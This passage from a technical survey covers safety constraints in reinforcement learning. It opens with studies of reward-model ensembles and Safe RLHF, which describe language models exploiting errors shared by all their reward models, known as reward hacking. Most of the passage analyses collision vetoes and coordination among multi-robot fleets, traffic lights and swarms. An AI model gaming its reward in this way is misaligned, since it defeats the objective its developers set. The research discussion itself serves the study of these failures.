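In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several scoring models and gave each answer the lowest of their scores. This sharply reduced overoptimisation, although they judged the answers with a larger scoring model that stood in for human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles whose models differed in their initial training on text worked better than those whose models differed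 only in their final training, but even the better ensembles shared some errors across all their models. A language model can exploit an error that every scoring model makes, just as the goal learner can exploit a hazard that every constraint network misses.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses constrained training instead. One model scores helpfulness, another scores harm as a cost, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight between them. Harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless ones below, and the constraint limits the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Taking the highest cost from several harm models would guard against errors in each score, but the average could still meet the limit despite the one very harmful answer. To rule that answer out, a developer would also need a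 limit on individual answers, such as a threshold veto.

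## Constraints between several agents

Vetoing a lone robot's actions can protect people because those actions largely determine whether anyone is harmed. When several robots share a space, driving through a doorway may be harmless or cause a crash, depending on what another robot does at the same moment. A constraint learner that rates only its own robot's actions must therefore assume something about what all the others will do.

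### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots face each other across a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Both choose simultaneously whether to enter or wait. If both enter, they collide, which has a constraint value of −8 for each. Every other combination is harmless, and each robot's goal learner prefers entering.

If the other robot enters with probability *p*, entering has a constraint value of −8*p*. A veto with a limit of −2 permits it as long as *p* is at most 0.25. The outcome depends on what each constraint learner assumes:

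| Assumption about the other robot | Value of entering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It does whatever is best for both | 0 | Both enter and collide |
| It enters 20 per cent of the time, as in past encounters | −1.6 | Both enter and collide |
| It may do the worst | −8 | Both wait forever |

Under the optimistic assumption, a robot learns as if it also controlled the other robot. Distributed Q-learning, a method for teams that share one reward, makes this assumption. Fernandez-Gauna, Etxeberria-Agiriano and Graña (2015) explain in *Learning Multirobot Hose Transportation and Deployment by Distributed Round-Robin Q-Learning* that each agent stores values only for its own actions and changes a value only when it goes up. A constraint learner that followed this rule would value entering at 0 permanently after one harmless entry, however many collisions followed.

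The estimate of −1.6 is harder to fault because it correctly describes past encounters, in which the other robot usually waited. But both robots have the same estimate, so neither veto blocks entry and both goal learners choose to enter. The robots are then certain to collide, although a collision had looked 20 per cent likely.

If two robots have separate vetoes and each veto permits entering the same space, both robots can enter at once and collide. More accurate estimates for each robot's own actions can't rule this out. One veto must forbid entering, so the robots need a way to settle which of them gives way.

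The robots could choose at random whether to enter. If each enters with probability 0.2 at every step until at least one does, the probability that they collide before one gets through is 0.2/(2 − 0.2), or about 11 per cent, and the standoff lasts 2.8 steps on average. Lowering the probability of entering to 0.02 cuts the risk to 1 per cent but lengthens the standoff to 25 steps, and the risk reaches zero only if neither robot ever enters.

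### Joint vetoes, turns and messages

A joint-action veto rates combinations of actions. At the doorway, it removes "both enter" and leaves the other three combinations. A central arbiter can then choose the remaining combination with the highest total goal value.

If each robot runs its own copy of this arbiter, the copies must also break ties in the same way. At the doorway, letting robot A go first is as good as letting robot B go first. If A's copy picks A and B's copy picks B, both robots enter, although neither copy chose a forbidden combination. Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues note that Team Q-learning, which learns values for joint actions, assumes that every state has only one best combination. That assumption fails at the doorway because two combinations are equally good.

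The number of combinations also grows very quickly. The next table assumes five possible moves per robot.

| Robots | Joint actions to rate in each state | Actions to rate if each robot rates only its own | Steps for everyone to move once, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 625 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 | 10 |

Rating pairs of robots instead would take only 1,125 values for ten robots (45 pairs × 25 values per pair). Pairwise ratings can represent collisions between two robots, but not a bridge that can carry two robots and collapses under three.

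A fixed order of precedence avoids joint actions. If A always moves first, B can see whether the doorway is occupied before it decides, so B needs only a value for each of its own actions. This slows the robots down, since each of ten robots moves only once every ten steps. If A's side always has right of way, steady traffic from that side can also keep B waiting forever.

Designers can set precedence through traffic rules, but these are hard to compute. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Robot Swarms*, a master's thesis by Douchan (2018), cites proofs that finding conflict-free traffic laws is computationally intractable even in simple gridworlds, and that the same is true of planning the best collision-free routes for many robots. The thesis also describes Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, a popular navigation method that guarantees collision-free paths without a central planner if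 every robot uses it and has data on the others' shapes and velocities. The method doesn't guarantee that the robots will reach their destinations quickly.

Robots that communicate can settle each case as it comes up. In coordinated reinforcement learning, another method that Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues describe, each robot exchanges values only with the robots whose actions affect it. Messages pass through the group once to find the best combination of actions and again to announce it, which can take too long for a robot in motion. Messages can also get lost, so a robot that receives none has to wait. If A and B both announce at the same moment that they are entering, they still need a rule for who yields.

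### Four robots and a hose

Fernandez-Gauna and colleagues had robots take turns so that each could have its own veto. In their simulation, four robots on a 19-by-19 grid must carry the tip of a hose to a goal without driving over the hose, overstretching it, bumping into each other or leaving the grid. Breaking any of these constraints gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, while reaching the goal gives 10.

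Each robot has a goal learner and three veto modules. One module tracks the neighbouring robots' positions and learns which moves overstretch the hose. The second uses four yes-or-no signals for obstacles, including the hose, and the third uses only the robot's own position to keep it on the grid. After a move breaches a module's constraint, that module vetoes the move whenever its inputs are the same. The obstacle module has 16 possible inputs and five moves, so it has only 80 combinations to learn. Each veto also applies to all 125 combinations of moves the other three robots could make.

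The method works because only one robot moves at a time. If all four moved together, a module could wrongly attribute a collision to its own robot's move when another robot had caused it. Each robot can also safely stand still, since that doesn't stretch the hose any further, but the team can still get stuck.

The method learned to reach the goal after about 4,000 runs. By then, the tip of the hose had visited about 275 cells. Distributed Q-learning, Team Q-learning and coordinated reinforcement learning never reached the goal in up to a million runs, and none took the tip to more than about 120 cells. These three methods had neither turns nor veto modules, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of those two features contributed. The researchers averaged only three repetitions of each experiment.

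A successful run can't contain a breach, because any breach would have ended the run. The modules learned from breaches during training, but the researchers don't report how many occurred or how often the trained robots still failed.

After training, the robots can save time by planning in turn and then all moving at once. Each robot chooses a move and sends the next robot a list of the situations that could result. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of robots. But the vetoes remain valid only if moving together has the same result as moving in turn. For example, robot B can safely enter a doorway after robot A has left it, but they collide if they start at the same moment and A is slow.

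### Learning what a neighbour loses

Some constraints concern the trouble one agent causes another. In W-learning, the learner with the most to lose chooses the action. *Distributed W-Learning* (Dusparic and Cahill, 2009) extends this method to a network of traffic lights. Each junction has learners for its own aims and a "remote" learner for every aim of every neighbouring junction. A remote learner receives the neighbour's state and reward at each step and estimates how the local lights affect them. Neighbours can have different aims and sets of signals because they exchange only states and rewards.

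The local and remote learners compete with their expected losses *W*, as in ordinary W-learning, but the junction can scale down the remote ones:

$$W_{\text{win}}=\max\big(W_{\text{local}},\;C\times W_{\text{remote}}\big)$$

The cooperation coefficient *C* is the weight given to the neighbours' losses, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight). A robot at the doorway using this rule might lose 3 by waiting, while its neighbour would lose 8 in a collision. With *C* = 0.2, the neighbour's loss would count as 1.6, so the robot would enter. It would wait only if *C* were above 0.375. Even with *C* = 1, the robot would enter if its own loss from waiting were large enough, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the neighbour's constraint is met.

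Dusparic and Cahill tested the method on a simulated map of central Dublin with 62 controllable junctions. Reducing congestion was a goal at every junction, and giving priority to buses was also a goal at 46 of them. In light traffic, with the best level of cooperation, waiting times were 38 per cent of those without cooperation for cars and 32 per cent for buses. In heavy traffic, they were 72 per cent for cars and 74 per cent for buses.

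Partial cooperation with the neighbours worked best, with *C* at 0.2 in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic. No cooperation gave the worst results, and full cooperation the second worst. When the lights responded only to buses, other vehicles built up and blocked the roads, so the buses waited longer than under ordinary fixed-cycle lights.

The experiment measured delays, which the method reduced but could not eliminate. The experiment did not include a hard constraint, such as keeping an exit clear for ambulances.

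### One safety network for a fleet

A fleet with a single owner can have a central constraint learner. Guo and Bürger's *Predictive Safety Network for Resource-constrained Multi-agent Systems* considers warehouse robots that must never run out of battery but share only two charging stations. Whether a robot can safely take another job depends on how many others will soon need a charger.

Rating every joint action was impractical. With ten robots, a standard deep Q-learning system had 280 million possible actions, and its network took up 2 gigabytes. The researchers therefore let the safety network choose only how many robots should try to charge, from none to all of them, which gives 11 options for ten robots.

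At each decision, the system works as follows:

1. The safety network receives a map of the warehouse and all battery levels. For each option, it predicts the battery levels 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps ahead.
2. The arbiter rejects every option whose predicted levels come too close to the unsafe region. The designer sets the margin.
3. Task networks, one copy for each robot, choose the most productive jobs that the remaining options allow.
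4. If no option passes, the arbiter falls back on the one that sends the most robots to charge.

This is a threshold veto on predicted battery levels instead of Q-values, so people can read the predictions directly. In tests of up to 1,000 steps, which ended early if any battery ran out, the results were:

| Robots | Jobs completed | Steps completed | Best simple charging rule: jobs | Steps under that rule |
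|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1,000 | 273 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 453 | 1,000 | 305 | 970 |
| 15 | 382 | 992 | 161 | 142 |

For each fleet size, the table shows the simple rule that completed the most jobs. With five robots, that rule beat the safety network because there was little competition for chargers. The network prevented violations in tests with five and ten robots, but not with 15.

A learner that handled jobs and charging together managed only 58 jobs and 120 steps with ten robots. Guo and Bürger attribute this to the reward for a job being immediate while the penalty for failing to charge is delayed. This is some of the clearest evidence for learning a shared constraint separately. Conventional planning also slowed sharply as robots were added. Google's planning software needed 0.2 seconds to plan for five robots, 3.5 hours for ten and more than 20 hours for 15. Training the safety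 network took half an hour, 2 hours and 5 hours respectively, and the trained network could then be used for every decision.

Guo and Bürger's safety condition compares the network's final training error with the margin. But the condition limits the total error over a batch of predictions, so a single prediction can still be wrong by more than the margin. In the ten-robot fleet, training converged sooner with a wider margin, but the robots went to charge more often.

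The same safety network worked when new jobs arrived twice as often or half as often, so the designer didn't have to retrain it for each workload. But the researchers never changed the warehouse layout, and list adapting to new layouts as future work.

### Swarms without communication

Small, cheap robots often can't run a central network or exchange messages. *Swarms Can be Rational* by Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka (2019) describes robots that each have a few ready-made methods for reacting to an imminent collision, such as backing away for a short or a long time. Each robot learns which method to use.

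The robots learn from time. Let $A_i$ be the time robot *i* spends avoiding a collision and $P_i$ the time it then works undisturbed. The robot tries to minimise

$$\frac{A_i+n_aA_0}{A_i+P_i}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of other robots it disturbs and $A_0$ an estimate of the time each of them loses. If a robot spends 2 seconds avoiding a collision and then works for 8, the cost is 0.2. If it also forces another robot to spend 3 seconds getting out of the way, the cost rises to 0.5.

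Douchan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, any change that helps one robot also reduces the time lost by the whole group if an exact version of this cost is used. Robots that each improve their own score therefore settle on a combination that no single robot can improve, though another combination may be better. One assumption is that collisions happen to all robots at the same time. Real collisions may not be mutual, since a robot that senses only what is in front of it won't react to one approaching from behind.

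The researchers tested groups of four and eight real robots collecting pucks for an hour, as well as a simulated warehouse. The real robots collected significantly more pucks with the new learning methods than with an earlier version. In the simulated warehouse, learning was clearly better than the original avoidance method with one set of reactions and slightly better with another.

Learning reduced the time the robots lost to coordination but did not eliminate collisions, and the researchers don't report whether the robots touched each other less often. The cost function has no term for damage, so a quick bump can score better than a slow, careful detour.

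*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, May 2026) divides the choice of reaction among several learners inside each robot. The robot has eight sensors, each with its own learner and only two states, "clear" and "robot nearby". A single table covering every combination of sensor readings would need 2⁸ = 256 states, while the eight learners need 16 in total. If the sensors could also detect which way a neighbour was heading, the single table would need 43 million states and the learners 72. The difference matters because some of these robots have only a few kilobytes of memory.

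When any sensor detects a neighbour, all eight modules vote for a direction. A module with a clear view votes for its own direction, and the others vote for the direction they have learned to prefer. An arbiter called the council adds up the votes, gives some weight to adjacent directions, and picks a direction at random, with a higher chance for those with more votes.

No module has a veto. If a robot has one robot in front of it and another behind, its front module may vote to go backwards and its rear module to go forwards, because neither has information about the other's neighbour. If neighbouring directions get negligible weight, the robot then has a one-in-four chance of heading towards another robot.

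Shtossel and Kaminka simulated 4 to 36 robots in three arenas and measured the number of items they collected. With up to 12 robots in the first arena, every method did about equally well, including random choice. In more crowded conditions with a single central base, the modular version matched a standard avoidance program but did worse than a learner with the full table. With two bases, the modular version beat random choice but did worse than the avoidance program. The researchers suspect the modules couldn't distinguish some important situations.

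Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced a reward that included an estimate of the burden on other robots with one that counted only the robot's own time. The full-table learner did much worse, while the modular version performed about as well as before. The researchers say they can't explain this.

One possible reason is that the reward has less influence on the modular version. Modules with a clear view always vote the same way, and the random draw dilutes what the others have learned. If so, the robustness would also have a drawback for safety, because a heavier penalty for collisions might also have little effect. The study doesn't report collisions, so its results don't show whether this happens.

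### When the other agents keep learning

At the doorway, the value to A of entering is −8*p*, where *p* is the probability that B enters, so it changes whenever B's behaviour does. Suppose A has learned a value of −1.6 because B entered 20% of the time. B's goal learner then improves, and B starts to enter 60% of the time. The true value for A falls to −4.8, but A's veto still permits entering because its estimate is based on B's earlier behaviour.

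With a learning rate of 0.1, one collision lowers A's estimate to −2.24, and A begins to wait. If B's estimate stays above the limit, B finds the doorway free every time and always enters. The robots have then learned which of them goes first, but only after a collision. If the collision pushes both estimates below the limit, both robots wait. After two harmless exploratory entries, a robot's estimate is back at about −1.8. If both estimates recover at around the same time, the robots collide again.

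A worst-case value doesn't go out of date in this way, because it doesn't depend on *p*. Values for joint actions are also stable if the harm is immediate, since "both enter" is worth −8 whatever the robots have learned. They can change when the harm comes later. If two robots enter a long corridor from opposite ends and B has always backed out in time, "both enter" looks harmless until B learns to keep going.

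Taking turns has a similar limit. In the hose task, each veto module learns from the immediate result of its own robot's move, before any other robot acts. But the goal learner's update covers a full round, including the other three robots' moves, so its values can shift while those robots are still learning.

Designers can reduce the problem by training in stages. Dusparic and Cahill let the traffic lights learn Q-values first and losses later, then measured performance using the learned values. Performance was inconsistent during exploration, which they warn must be solved before the method is used on real roads. Guo and Bürger trained the safety network first, then let the task networks learn while it vetoed unsafe actions. They note that the safety network's predictions are valid only if the fleet follows the associated safety policy. This is easier to ensure when one system controls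 every robot.

If another company's robots use the same doorway, an update to their software can change *p* even if nothing in this fleet changes. Freezing this fleet's constraint learners doesn't prevent this.
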